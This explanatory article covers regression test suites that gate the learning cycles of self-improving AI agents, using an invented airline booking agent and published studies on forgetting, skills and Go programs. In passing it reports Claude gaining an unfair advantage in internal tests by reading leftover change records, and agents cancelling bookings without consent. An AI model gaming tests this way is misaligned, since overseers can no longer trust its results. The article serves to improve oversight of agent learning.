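# Test suites that must pass before an agent learns further

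## Tests, learned parts of an agent, and learning cycles

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads the situation, takes an action such as querying a database or messaging a customer, reads the result and continues. Some agents also learn from experience. After a batch of tasks, software (sometimes the agent itself) reviews the record of what went wrong, then rewrites the agent's instructions, adds to its stored notes or retrains the underlying model. These changes can wipe out abilities the agent already had. One safeguard is a suite of named tests, with at least one for each part of the agent that learns, all of which must pass before the agent learns further.

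The arrangement has no standard name, but a few terms describe its parts. A segment is a named part of an agent that learning can change, such as a router (which decides which model or tool handles a request), a memory retriever (which picks the stored notes the model will see) or a library of skills. A segment test is a named test of one segment, with fixed inputs and a pass mark. The required-green set is the tests that must all pass before the next learning cycle may start. A gate is any rule that lets a change go ahead only under stated test conditions. Much of this vocabulary comes from software engineering, where teams had long faced a similar problem because many people change one program and any of them can break the others' work.

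### Smoke tests, regression tests and "green"

James Governor, an industry analyst, traces the term "smoke test" from plumbing to electrical engineering and then to programming. Plumbers put smoke through closed pipes to find leaks before they let the water in. Electronics engineers switched on a new circuit board, and if smoke came out, they switched it off and didn't need to test it further.

*Daily Build and Smoke Test* (McConnell, 1996) describes how Microsoft and some other companies used smoke tests for software. Every day the team compiled all its source files, joined them into one working program (the "build") and checked it quickly with a smoke test. Windows NT 3.0 had 5.6 million lines of code in 40,000 files, and the team built it daily even though a full build took up to 19 hours. McConnell wanted the smoke test to exercise the whole system from end to end without being exhaustive.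 A pass means only that the program is stable enough to test more thoroughly. For a learning agent, the verification suite provides that more thorough testing, with a slower and fuller set of segment tests that checks whether required behaviour is present.

Daily testing also made faults easier to trace. If the product worked on Day 17 and failed on Day 18, something in between broke it. Similarly, a team that tests its agent after every learning cycle has only one change to suspect when a test fails, rather than the twenty it would have if it tested every twentieth cycle.

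A regression is a loss of performance on something an earlier version did better. A regression test reruns an old check after a change to see whether the old behaviour still works. Programmers often write one when they fix a bug. The test reproduces the bug, and they run it after every later change, so over the years the suite becomes a record of past bugs. The same test can be both a smoke test and a regression test, because "smoke" describes how shallow the check is and "regression" describes what the team uses it for.

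*Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) traces the word "green" to the testing tools that followed JUnit, a Java testing framework from the late 1990s. Many of them showed a progress bar that stayed green while tests passed and turned red if any failed. One failure fails the whole build; in Fowler's words, "99.9% green is still red". He also runs the full suite before he starts on a change, because if the build were already failing, he could not tell whether his own work had caused the failure. A required-green set applies that habit to an agent, where the case for it is somewhat stronger because the next cycle learns from what the agent does now, so a damaged agent also produces damaged experience.

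### What an agent can learn

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience in order to do better later. The effect has to last, so an agent that follows a user's instruction for one conversation does not qualify. The survey describes evolution without any human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. A year later, *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) described a working platform at the software company Uniphore that lets some changes go live without human approval.

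Wang and Qi write an agent as A = (θ, p, T, K). The weights θ are the numbers inside the neural network, which engineers change by fine-tuning, or training the network further on new examples. The system prompt p is the standing instructions the model reads before every task. The tool schemas T describe what each tool does and what inputs it takes. K stands for the skills. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) describes a skill as a reusable piece of guidance made up of a short description, a body of instructions and sometimes code. The description is in the prompt at every step, while the body loads only when the agent calls the skill.

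The last two items on the list are memory and architecture. Gao and colleagues count memory, the notes an agent keeps from earlier tasks, as part of its context, alongside the prompt. They also include architecture, the control flow that determines when each component runs and which model does each piece of the work.

An agent can also learn by rewriting a program. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write game-playing programs with no neural network in them. Codex read scores, logs and videos of failed games, edited the code and tried again. In the Atari game Breakout, the score rose from 387 to 507, then 839, then 864, the maximum. Weng calls this process heuristic learning. It improves the code, its tests and its experiment records without changing the weights of the language model that does the editing.

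### One learning cycle

A learning cycle runs from collected experience to a decision about a change. Wang and Qi use an airline's customer-service agent as their example. The platform stores traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did, and sorts the failures by kind, such as a wrong sequence of tool calls, outdated knowledge or a poor prompt. In some traces, the agent cancelled bookings without asking the customer. The platform chooses which part of the agent to change, in this case the prompt, and adds a line telling the agent to confirm before any cancellation. The changed agent is the candidate, and the version still serving customers is the incumbent. A verifier, which may be an ordinary program or a second language model, then scores the candidate. If the candidate passes, it replaces the incumbent and produces the traces for the next cycle. Otherwise, the incumbent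 stays in service.

*Skill-V* (2026) puts the same loop into symbols for a skill library:

L(m+1) = Update(L(m), D(m))

L(m) is version m of the library. D(m) is the experience collected with that version: the tasks, the agent's actions on each, and whether each attempt succeeded. The update may add a missing skill, revise an existing one, or leave the library unchanged, which is acceptable because the experience may not support a change.

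Gao and colleagues give a more general form, in which an update rule f turns the present agent Π, its trajectory τ (the sequence of observations and actions) and the feedback r into a new agent Π′. They define the aim as maximizing the total of U(Π_j, T_j), the score of each version j on the task it meets at that point. The total leaves out version ten's score on task one unless that task comes up again, so an update rule can score well while the agent loses old abilities. A required-green set makes passing the old tasks a condition for every version.

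Weng's experiments contain a small gate of this kind. For a batch of 342 unattended runs across 57 Atari games, Codex had instructions to simplify the code after each new best score and to keep the simpler version only after checking that the score had not dropped. This check covers only the score in one game. An agent that does many things needs a test for each, because fixing one part often harms another.

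### How a repair damages something else

A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one because both skills use the same weights. Suppose a network has learned task A and engineers then train it on task B. The training adjusts weights to reduce errors on B, including some that were important for A. Unless the training data also includes examples of A, the training does not correct the new errors on A. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) describes the result as an abrupt loss of what the network knew about A, known as catastrophic forgetting.

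Modern language models also forget. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) compares a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights before and after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell substantially on three benchmarks outside mathematics: TriviaQA (general knowledge), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). A common precaution is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, such as LoRA, the best-known type. Removing an add-on restores the original model exactly, so *ReasonCACHE* treats add-ons as safe from forgetting. But an agent at work has its add-on attached, and can still forget. In tests on the small model Qwen3-4B, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that LoRA and standard fine-tuning both learned the new task and both forgot a good deal of the old ones.

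Prompts and skills can harm old behaviour even though they leave the weights alone. Every line of a prompt reaches the model on every task, including tasks the line has nothing to do with. When Wang and Qi deployed three approved prompt edits on 50 airline tasks, the edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation between runs, some for the better and some for the worse. *SkillAligner* (2026) counts tasks that an agent solves without skills but fails when given relevant ones. This regression rate was between 10% and 11.5% for each of three models, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the two smaller ones.

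Tank and Nama ran agents on office tasks with and without skill libraries, in 18 combinations of library, agent and benchmark. Across all 18, the libraries turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, and every combination had some losses. They then read the traces of the 81 losses on one benchmark, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In 59 of them, the skill's procedure led the agent to misread inputs it had read correctly without the skill, for instance by taking a figure from the wrong table. In another 14, the agent had not opened any skill, and the short skill descriptions in the prompt were apparently enough to change its behaviour. The split between causes is provisional because it comes from reading traces and not from a controlled experiment.

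Skills can also interfere with each other. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that 70 of 72 trained digit-handling skills would have passed a test on their own, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model had to apply both in one call. The experimenters trained these skills into the weights, so they offer the result as a reason to test written skills in combination and do not claim that written skills fail in the same way.

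Rewriting code can also damage abilities an agent already has. Weng's Breakout program got stuck at a score of 387, with the ball repeating the same path and hitting no new bricks. Codex broke the loop by occasionally shifting the paddle's aim. Late in the game, with few bricks left, the same shift pulled the paddle away from the ball, so Codex had to add a rule that phased it out as the ball came close. Weng lists other ways an agent can get worse: a stored memory can keep steering it wrongly, a patch to a shared interface can silently break code that relies on it, and rules can pile up until the agent can no longer maintain them. He proposes preserving old abilities as regression tests, recordings of good runs and replays with fixed random numbers. His essay makes an engineering case for these tests but does not measure their effect by comparing runs with and without them.

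### Where learned parts differ from ordinary code

A programmer who tests a sorting function can assume that the same input will give the same output, and that they know what that output should be. Either assumption may fail for a learned part.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and simulated customers in tests vary too. Wang and Qi measured the effect by rerunning the tasks with their airline agent unchanged. The outcome differed on 8% of tasks, with a 95% interval from 2% to 16%. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become worse. Tank and Nama's 324 losses and 553 gains call for the same caution, because they ran each task only once per condition. Code of the kind Codex wrote for Weng is easier to test, because a replay with fixed random numbers gives the same game each time.

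The other difficulty is what software testers call the oracle problem. A test oracle supplies the correct answer against which a test compares the actual one. Ordinary software sometimes lacks an oracle too, but much of what an agent does has no complete specification. Nobody has written down every acceptable reply to a customer who wants to cancel a flight, or the one right set of memories to retrieve for a given question. Testers use substitutes, which are sometimes wrong. The program that graded Tank and Nama's spreadsheet tasks could not recalculate certain modern Excel formulas, so it marked correct formulas as failures, and they had to grade 226 results again. In Wang and Qi's airline tests, a language-model judge scored 80 attempts that they had also checked against the final state of the database. The judge passed 4 attempts that had failed the database check and failed 8 that had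 passed it.

Regression testing partly gets around not knowing the right answer by using the incumbent's output as the expected one. It needs no specification, and it detects change reliably if the output is repeatable. But it also preserves the incumbent's mistakes, and a candidate that gives a different and better answer will fail. Testers can instead check a relation between two outputs without knowing the right answer to either. For example, a narrowed search should not return more results than the original broad search.

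## What a named segment test contains

A segment test has eight fields: its name, the segment it covers, the inputs, the scoring method, the pass mark, the number of runs, the baseline version and the owner. Take an invented agent that handles bookings for an airline. Its message router decides whether a customer wants to book, change or cancel a flight, or just has a question. Memory retrieval finds the stored notes on that customer, and the tool-call segment turns the request into database operations. A confirmation step asks the customer before any cancellation, and a final-answer segment writes the closing message. Learning can change all five. The test for the confirmation step might look like this:

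| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | confirm-before-cancel |
| Segment | Confirmation before cancellation |
| Inputs | 40 scripted conversations; the customer agrees to cancel in 20 and refuses or changes the subject in 20 |
| Scoring method | A program reads the log and checks that the agent cancelled if the customer agreed, and only after the customer agreed |
| Pass mark | No failures |
| Number of runs | 5 per conversation, 200 in all |
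| Baseline version | Version 17, which had no failures |
| Owner | The refunds team |

### What each field is for

The name and the segment help an engineer find a fault. If the agent had only one overall score, a fall from 96% to 94% would not show which part had changed. The name must also stay the same from cycle to cycle so that engineers can compare today's result with last month's.

The test's inputs stay fixed so that a change in the result points to a change in the agent. They include the starting state, such as which bookings are in the database, and every run needs a fresh copy of that state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier runs.

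The inputs also need cases where the behaviour should not occur. A team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything, as Anthropic learned while testing web search. In confirm-before-cancel, half the conversations have a customer who agrees, because an agent that never cancelled anything would pass every conversation in which the customer refuses.

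Unclear inputs cause failures that aren't the agent's fault. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, required a script without giving a file path, but the tests checked for it at one specific path. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, which shows that the task is solvable and that the scoring accepts a correct answer.

Without a pass mark, someone has to decide whether a result is good enough after seeing it. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a testing checklist based on Google's machine-learning systems, suggests combining an absolute mark, such as an error rate below 5%, with a limit on how much the error rate may change from the previous release. If the booking agent had only a limit on change of one percentage point per cycle, its router could get ten points worse over ten cycles and pass every time. An absolute mark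 alone would let the router pass even if its error rate jumped from 1% to 4.9% in one cycle. The checklist also recommends separate marks for important groups of inputs, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%.

The number of runs matters because the agent's behaviour varies. Suppose it succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Over three runs, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.25³) and a 42% chance of succeeding every time (0.75³). The field therefore has to include both the number of runs and the rule for combining them. Anthropic recommends requiring success on every run for agents whose users need consistent behaviour. The team needs more runs to detect smaller losses.

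The baseline version identifies the incumbent whose result the candidate must match. Without it, a relative pass mark has no fixed meaning, and the team may compare results from two different versions of the test. A stored baseline also needs care. Breck and colleagues warn against "golden tests", which partly train a model and compare its results with those of an older one. When such a test fails, the result gives little insight into why, and the tests are hard to maintain without blindly replacing the stored results.

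The owner decides whether a failure comes from the agent or from the test, and fixes the test when it goes out of date. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 70.4% relied on developers to test as a side task and 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria. Several of the Google teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed had assumed that another team, upstream or downstream, would notice their problems. Sometimes the other team would have, but it could also miss them because it had different requirements or because a small system's errors disappeared in the noise of a larger one.

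A training page from Anthropic shows a test file in a similar format, for a coding agent at an insurer. The file has a name, a source, the version of the code to start from, a prompt, the folders the agent may change and five checks, all of which must pass. It has no entries for runs, baseline or owner, and the accompanying script runs each test once. The task is to add logging to a program that reports the status of claims. In the example, someone shortens the agent's instructions and deletes a rule against logging whole responses. The rule looks redundant because a separate safeguard already blocks fields tagged as personal data. The agent then logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. The check for tagged fields passes because nobody had tagged that one, but another check fails because the log contains the response itself.

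### Smoke tests and verification tests

Each segment needs a smoke test and a verification test. The smoke test checks that the segment loads, that the next program can read its output, and that a few known inputs give the right answers. It takes seconds, so it runs before the verification test.

The smoke test and the verification test can each catch a fault that the other misses. Breck and colleagues describe a model that needs a newer version of a library than the production server has, so the server cannot load it. If this happened to the booking agent's router after retraining, the router might get 196 of 200 messages right on a test machine with the new library, then fail to start on the server that customers use. A smoke test on that server would catch the problem with a single message. The verification test would also catch it if run on that server, but would take longer.

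Suppose retraining leaves the router unable to handle negation, so it sends "Please don't cancel my flight, I only want a different seat" to cancellations. The smoke test still passes because the router loads, returns valid output, and routes "Cancel my flight" correctly. Only a test with many phrasings would find the fault.

Even a large test can miss this kind of fault if nobody chose cases to expose it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of the language model BERT that classified text as positive or negative. The model was 91.5% accurate on the standard test sentences that contained negation, but it failed 84.8% of simple sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

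Smoke tests alone are a weak basis for letting an agent learn further. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines five levels of maturity and assigns the lowest to teams that have no formal measure beyond a smoke test at deployment.

### Four ways to score an output

The simplest scoring method compares the output with an exact answer. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, and it suits a router with a short list of possible routes. It works badly when many outputs are acceptable. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, contrasts an ordinary test, which asserts that f(x) = y, with a test for agents:

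P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ

Here f(x) is the agent's output on input x, φ is a condition that an acceptable output meets, and θ is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting it. More than one output may meet φ.

An exact-match check can also be too strict about the form of an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents reproduce scientific results. Anthropic found that the scoring rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were unclear or impossible to reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive surrounding software, the score rose to 95%. Because they made several changes together, the rise doesn't show how much strict matching had lowered the score.

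For an agent that acts on a database, a program can compare the database's final state with the expected one. This check would catch a booking agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. But the expected state can be wrong. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected.

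The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. If an agent cancels a booking without asking and the customer wanted it cancelled anyway, the database looks the same as if the agent had asked. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's steps. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. The two positions are compatible if a test checks only the required steps. The confirmation test checks only that the customer agreed before the agent cancelled.

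A metamorphic test checks a relation between two outputs, so the tester doesn't need the right answer to either. Ribeiro and colleagues use two kinds. In an invariance test, a change to the input should not change the output. For the booking agent, replacing "Lisbon" with "Oslo" in a message should not change where the router sends it. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests. In a directional test, the output should change in a known direction or not at all. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet's score more positive, but the same model failed 34.6% of these tests. Both kinds can use many real, unlabelled messages. However, a router that sent every message to the same place would pass every invariance test, so the suite still needs some tests with known answers.

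A second language model can act as judge when good outputs vary too much for a program to score. It reads the output and a rubric, a written list of what to look for. In an example from Anthropic, the rubric for a refund conversation covers whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. Anthropic recommends judging each quality separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Judges cost more than programs and can give different verdicts on the same output, so a team has to measure a judge's errors against human experts before using it to block changes.

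### A suite for the booking agent

The table below gives the invented agent one named test per segment, each with a smoke check and a fuller verification test.

| Test | Smoke check | Verification inputs | Scoring | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| route-message | Loads on the production server and routes three plain requests correctly | 200 messages with known routes | Exact answer | At least 190 right, and no more than 2 fewer than the incumbent |
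| fetch-notes | Returns notes in a readable format | 60 requests, each needing one particular note | Exact answer: the needed note is among the five it returns | At least 57 |
| make-tool-calls | Creates one test booking | 50 requests, with the customer's notes supplied | Final state of the database | At least 48 |
| confirm-before-cancel | Asks before one plain cancellation | 40 conversations, five runs each | Order of events in the log | No failures |
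| write-final-answer | Produces a message | 50 finished tasks, with the database record supplied | Language model as judge | At least 47 |

The pass marks differ because some errors do more harm than others. A customer whose message goes to the wrong place can usually write again, but a cancelled seat may already belong to someone else. The airline also requires confirmation for every cancellation, and a test that allowed one unconfirmed cancellation in 40 would let the agent break that rule.

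### Locating a fault, and faults between segments

If route-message fails and the other four tests pass, the engineers know to start with the router. This works because each test supplies its own inputs. The tool-call test, for instance, uses notes that a person wrote, so a fault in memory retrieval cannot make it fail.

Testers can isolate the ordinary code around a model in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a fake search service to check that a web-search tool raises an error for an empty query and produces an error message during an outage. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) replaces the language model itself with fixed replies, which makes each run repeatable and helps find faults in the surrounding code. But a test with fixed replies cannot detect that learning has made the model's own choices worse, so a learned segment also needs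 tests with the real model.

Names also help people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six worked unaided, six had a list of named capabilities, such as handling negation and understanding the order of events, and six had the list plus a tool that generated sentences from templates. The unaided testers covered 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated worth investigating. Those with only the list covered 7.5 capabilities and found 5.5 such bugs, and those who also had the tool found 6.2. The groups were small and tested only one model, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

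Testing segments in isolation makes faults easy to locate, but it also hides faults between segments. Suppose a learning cycle shortens the notes in the booking agent's memory, so that "4 May" becomes "4/5". The tool-call segment puts the month first and reads this as 5 April. A customer with flights on both days asks to cancel the one in May. The router recognises a cancellation, and memory retrieval finds the right note. The agent asks whether to cancel the flight on 4/5, and the customer agrees. The agent then cancels the April flight and tells the customer that the flight on 4/5 is cancelled.

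All five segment tests still pass because the memory test checks only that the right note is retrieved, and the other tests use notes that state the month. The suite also needs an end-to-end test that starts with the customer's message and checks the database after the whole agent has run. In this case, the May booking should be gone and the April booking should remain. If this test fails while the segment tests pass, the engineers should first check the data passed between segments.

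The boundary between the language model and the software around it is poorly tested in real agents. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that depended on the model's output. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught an average of 34% of them, ranging from 4% to 71% across the agents. The researchers then built a tool that writes tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions. Developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted.

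End-to-end tests run more slowly than segment tests and are harder to write. Huo and colleagues note that these tests usually need something close to a working deployment, with realistic users and a way to check files, databases and outside services. Random variation also builds up over a long task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a pyramid, with many fast tests of small parts at the bottom and fewer, slower tests at the top that give more confidence.

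### From machine-learning checklists to agent test suites

*The ML Test Score* and *Beyond Accuracy* predate today's agents, and each contributed part of this approach. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck and colleagues, listed 28 tests in four groups of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. Its final score was the lowest of its four group totals, so good monitoring could not make up for untested data. The infrastructure group included a gate, an automated system that had to approve each new model before it served users.

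Google's own teams had adopted the list unevenly, and none of its tests had more than 80% adoption among the 36 teams interviewed. Teams seldom ran an integration test of the whole process from training data to deployment, and when they did, they often left out the training.

CheckList, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, arranges tests in a grid with language capabilities as rows and test types as columns, so an empty cell shows where a test may be missing. They tried it with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model that already had public benchmarks, in-house tests and examples from past bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. CheckList tests what a model does without looking inside it, so its rows are abilities of the whole model, whereas a suite of segment tests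 uses the agent's parts as rows.

Tests of current agents tend to concentrate on the parts that learning changes least. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of testing effort went to parts such as tools and workflows, while the part where the model plans received under 5%. Only about 1% of tests covered prompts, which are among the easiest parts of an agent for a learning cycle to rewrite. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely covered failures that arise over several tool calls. Both studies looked at public code, so companies may have better private tests.

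Some companies lack a fast automatic test for what their agents do. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on human evaluation. Coding agents were a rare exception, because a program can check whether their code compiles and passes its tests. An insurance agent's mistakes might show up only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Waiting for this evidence would make the learning cycle very slow, so a gate for this kind of agent has to rely on quicker substitutes, such as expert review of a fixed set of cases.

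Published guidance recommends starting with a small suite and adding to it as the agent fails. Anthropic suggests beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including the manual checks developers already make before a release. Under the procedure on Anthropic's training page, the team that owned each production incident writes a permanent test for the suite. For the booking agent, the wrongly cancelled April flight would become a test called cancel-correct-date, with the same two bookings and the same request.

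Anthropic separates capability tests, which measure tasks the agent still struggles with, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. A capability test with a 30% pass rate would repeatedly block learning if passing it were required, so it has to stay out of the required suite until the agent passes it reliably. It can then join the regression tests to catch any later loss of the new ability.

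The suite also needs new cases as customers and their requests change. AWS warns that agents keep passing test sets that nobody refreshes while failures in real use go undetected. It also recommends shadow testing, which runs a new version alongside the live one on real traffic before the change reaches users. Teams examine the cases where the two versions differ, which can supply test inputs that nobody thought to write. There is no widely accepted standard for when a suite is large enough. Huo and colleagues report that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements, such as which edge cases to include and how many failures to accept.

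## What a failed test stops

Suppose the booking agent finishes a learning cycle and the candidate fails the confirm-before-cancel test. The airline's engineers could respond in four ways, which differ in what happens to the candidate, the version customers use, and further learning.

| Response | Candidate | Version in service | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the candidate | The team discards it | The incumbent stays | The next cycle starts from the incumbent |
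| Block its release | Training continues from it | The incumbent stays | Continues |
| Halt | The team keeps it only for diagnosis | The incumbent stays, unless it fails too | No cycle starts |
| Roll back | There may be none | A stored earlier version replaces the incumbent | Continues from the stored version, or halts |

The choice depends mostly on which version is bad and whether anyone knows why. If only the candidate fails, the engineers can reject it and lose one cycle's work, since the incumbent has not changed. If the candidate may need more training, they can keep training it without releasing it to customers. Halting makes sense when nobody can explain the failure, because the next cycle would use the same update procedure and much of the same experience. If the damaged version is already serving customers, rejecting new candidates doesn't help them, so the engineers have to roll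 back, and they can then halt until they find the cause.

### The required-green rule, state by state

Under the required-green rule, one failure in the required set halts all learning. The agent is always in one of four states:

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The software stores a copy of the incumbent, runs one learning cycle and produces a candidate | Testing |
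| Testing | The software runs the whole required-green set on the candidate | If every test passes, the candidate becomes the incumbent: learning. If any test fails or cannot run: halted |
| Halted | No learning cycle starts, and the failed test's owner looks for the cause | Once the owner has recorded the cause, and fixed the test if the test was wrong: restored |
| Restored | The software loads the last stored version that passed every test, and runs the whole set on it again | If every test passes: learning. Otherwise: halted |

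A test that cannot run counts as a failure. Otherwise, a crashed test server would let every candidate through. Wang and Qi apply the same principle to releases, and their platform deploys nothing if the evaluation fails or cannot run.

The restored version has passed before, but the engineers test it again because the stored copy may be incomplete, or something outside the agent may have changed, such as the booking database or the language model the agent calls.

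Version 17 of the booking agent is in service, and customers have complained that it asks for the same details twice. A learning cycle produces a candidate, version 18, by adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent not to make customers repeat themselves. Version 18 passes four of the five segment tests, but it fails 8 of 200 runs of the confirm-before-cancel test. Learning halts, and version 17 continues to serve customers.

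The refunds team owns the test, so it reads the logs. All 8 failures come from two conversations in which the customer says they might cancel and asks how much they would get back. Version 18 treated the question as consent and cancelled the flight. After the team records the cause, the software reloads version 17 and runs the whole set of tests on it, including the end-to-end test. Every test passes, and learning resumes.

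The complaints are still in the stored experience, so the next cycle could easily produce the same bad line again. The team therefore adds a note on the failure and a newly written example conversation. It does not use the test's own conversations, because the agent could learn the right response to those 40 cases and still get others wrong. The next candidate's prompt includes instructions not to ask again for a booking reference the agent already has, and to ask before every cancellation. This candidate passes every test and becomes the incumbent.

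Version 17 was never damaged, so the engineers could have rejected version 18 and gone straight to another cycle. But with automatic retries, a bad candidate will eventually pass by chance. Suppose a candidate that has become worse still has a 10% chance of passing, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the loop produces ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Halting the loop makes someone look for the cause after the first failure.

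However, a halt stops learning in all five segments even when only one has a fault, and some failures will be false alarms. A compromise is to reject candidates automatically but halt after three rejections in a row, or as soon as the incumbent fails. With at most three attempts, the chance in the example falls to 27%. An immediate halt is easier to justify for confirm-before-cancel, where one error can lose a customer their seat, than for write-final-answer.

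### Go programs that kept training

Programs that taught themselves the board game Go are a hard case for the required-green rule because their designers tested new versions without pausing the learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. A neural network guided the choice of moves, an optimiser (the software that adjusts the weights) trained the network on the games, and the improved network then played more games. DeepMind required a new network to win 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate self-play games. Meanwhile, the optimiser kept training. A network that failed supplied no games, but DeepMind kept its weights, and the next candidate was the same network with more training.

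*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a similar gate in KataGo, a program designed to learn with much less computing. KataGo saved a snapshot of its network's weights roughly every 250,000 training samples, and after every four snapshots it averaged recent ones to make a candidate. The candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network, so a candidate of equal strength had about an even chance of passing.

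KataGo's main run used at most 28 graphics processors. Two ran the gate, one or two trained the network and up to 24 played the games that supplied its data. The gate used about 7% of the processors, and training did not have to wait for its result. KataGo added randomness to its choice of moves in self-play to discover new ones, but Wu turned much of this off for the gate's test games to reduce noise and let both networks play as well as they could. A booking agent that tries unusual replies while it collects experience also needs separate settings for its tests, or the results will partly measure those experiments.

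Stopping training after a failed test would have made little sense for these programs. KataGo started from random play and improved through training. A candidate could lose its match because it had not yet trained enough, and only more training could fix that. Losing test games also did no harm beyond using computing time.

The gate did affect what the network learned from, because a network had to pass before it could generate games. KataGo trained on a moving window of recent data, which grew from 250,000 samples to about 22 million. If a damaged network had passed, training could have continued on its games long after a better network replaced it.

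DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, its successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero had a single network, which the optimiser updated continually, and always generated games with the latest weights. It still became extremely strong at Go and mastered chess and shogi, so this kind of learning can succeed without a gate. This does not show whether the gate helped AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind also changed other things between the two programs. Wu measured the value of several KataGo techniques by training networks without them, but did not test the gate this way.

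The Go results are also weak evidence about segment tests, because each gate was a contest between whole agents. A network could become worse at ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, and still win 55% of its games by improving elsewhere. A segment test with a fixed set of ladder positions could detect the decline. And since the gates blocked promotion while learning continued, they provide no comparison between halting learning and continuing it.

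Go is also unusually forgiving because every game has a clear result. A network that loses an important skill will tend to lose games, and the optimiser can then correct the weakness. A booking agent that stops asking for confirmation, by contrast, may save time in most conversations and receive no complaint for weeks, so learning from ordinary experience could even reinforce the fault.

### When the repair has to be learned

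Fixing some of the booking agent's failures may also require more training. Suppose the supplier of the router's language model withdraws it. The airline switches to a newer model, which misreads "Please don't cancel my flight" as a request to cancel. Every stored version of the router relied on the old model, so none still works. The router needs further training to pass the test, but the required-green rule blocks that training until the test passes.

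A repair cycle, which a person has to authorise, lets the agent move from the halted state to the testing state. The engineers copy the agent, keep the copy away from customers and allow learning to change only the router. The repaired agent can enter service and resume ordinary learning only when the whole required-green set passes. The other tests still have to run because the new router may send different messages to the unchanged segments after it. In the meantime, the airline can replace the router with a fixed menu or send messages to its staff.

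This is a smaller version of the Go programs' arrangement, because training continues while release stays blocked. It needs a limit on attempts, or the repair cycle becomes another loop that runs until a bad candidate passes by chance.

A deadlock can also arise when a team adds a test too early. If the airline introduces a new type of ticket, no stored version of the agent will know its rules, and a required test for them would halt learning at once. The agent has not lost an ability, so the new test belongs with Anthropic's capability tests, outside the required set. Staff can handle the new tickets until the agent passes the test reliably.

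### What a rollback restores

The restored state is only useful if the team can get the old agent back. Wang and Qi measured how well this works for prompt edits, using their simulated airline tasks. They call the property recoverability and describe it with three quantities:

- *g* is 0 if the platform kept the old version, so that undoing a change only means writing the old version back. It is 1 if the platform has to generate an undo and the verifier has to approve it.
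- *ρ* (rho), or restoration fidelity, is the share of tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as they had before the change.
- *β* (beta), or blast radius, is the share of tasks whose outcome differs while the change is in service.

Wang and Qi compared ρ with a noise floor, the agreement between two sets of runs of the unchanged agent. On 20 held-out tasks, that agreement was 95%, so even a perfect undo would have a ρ of only about 0.95.

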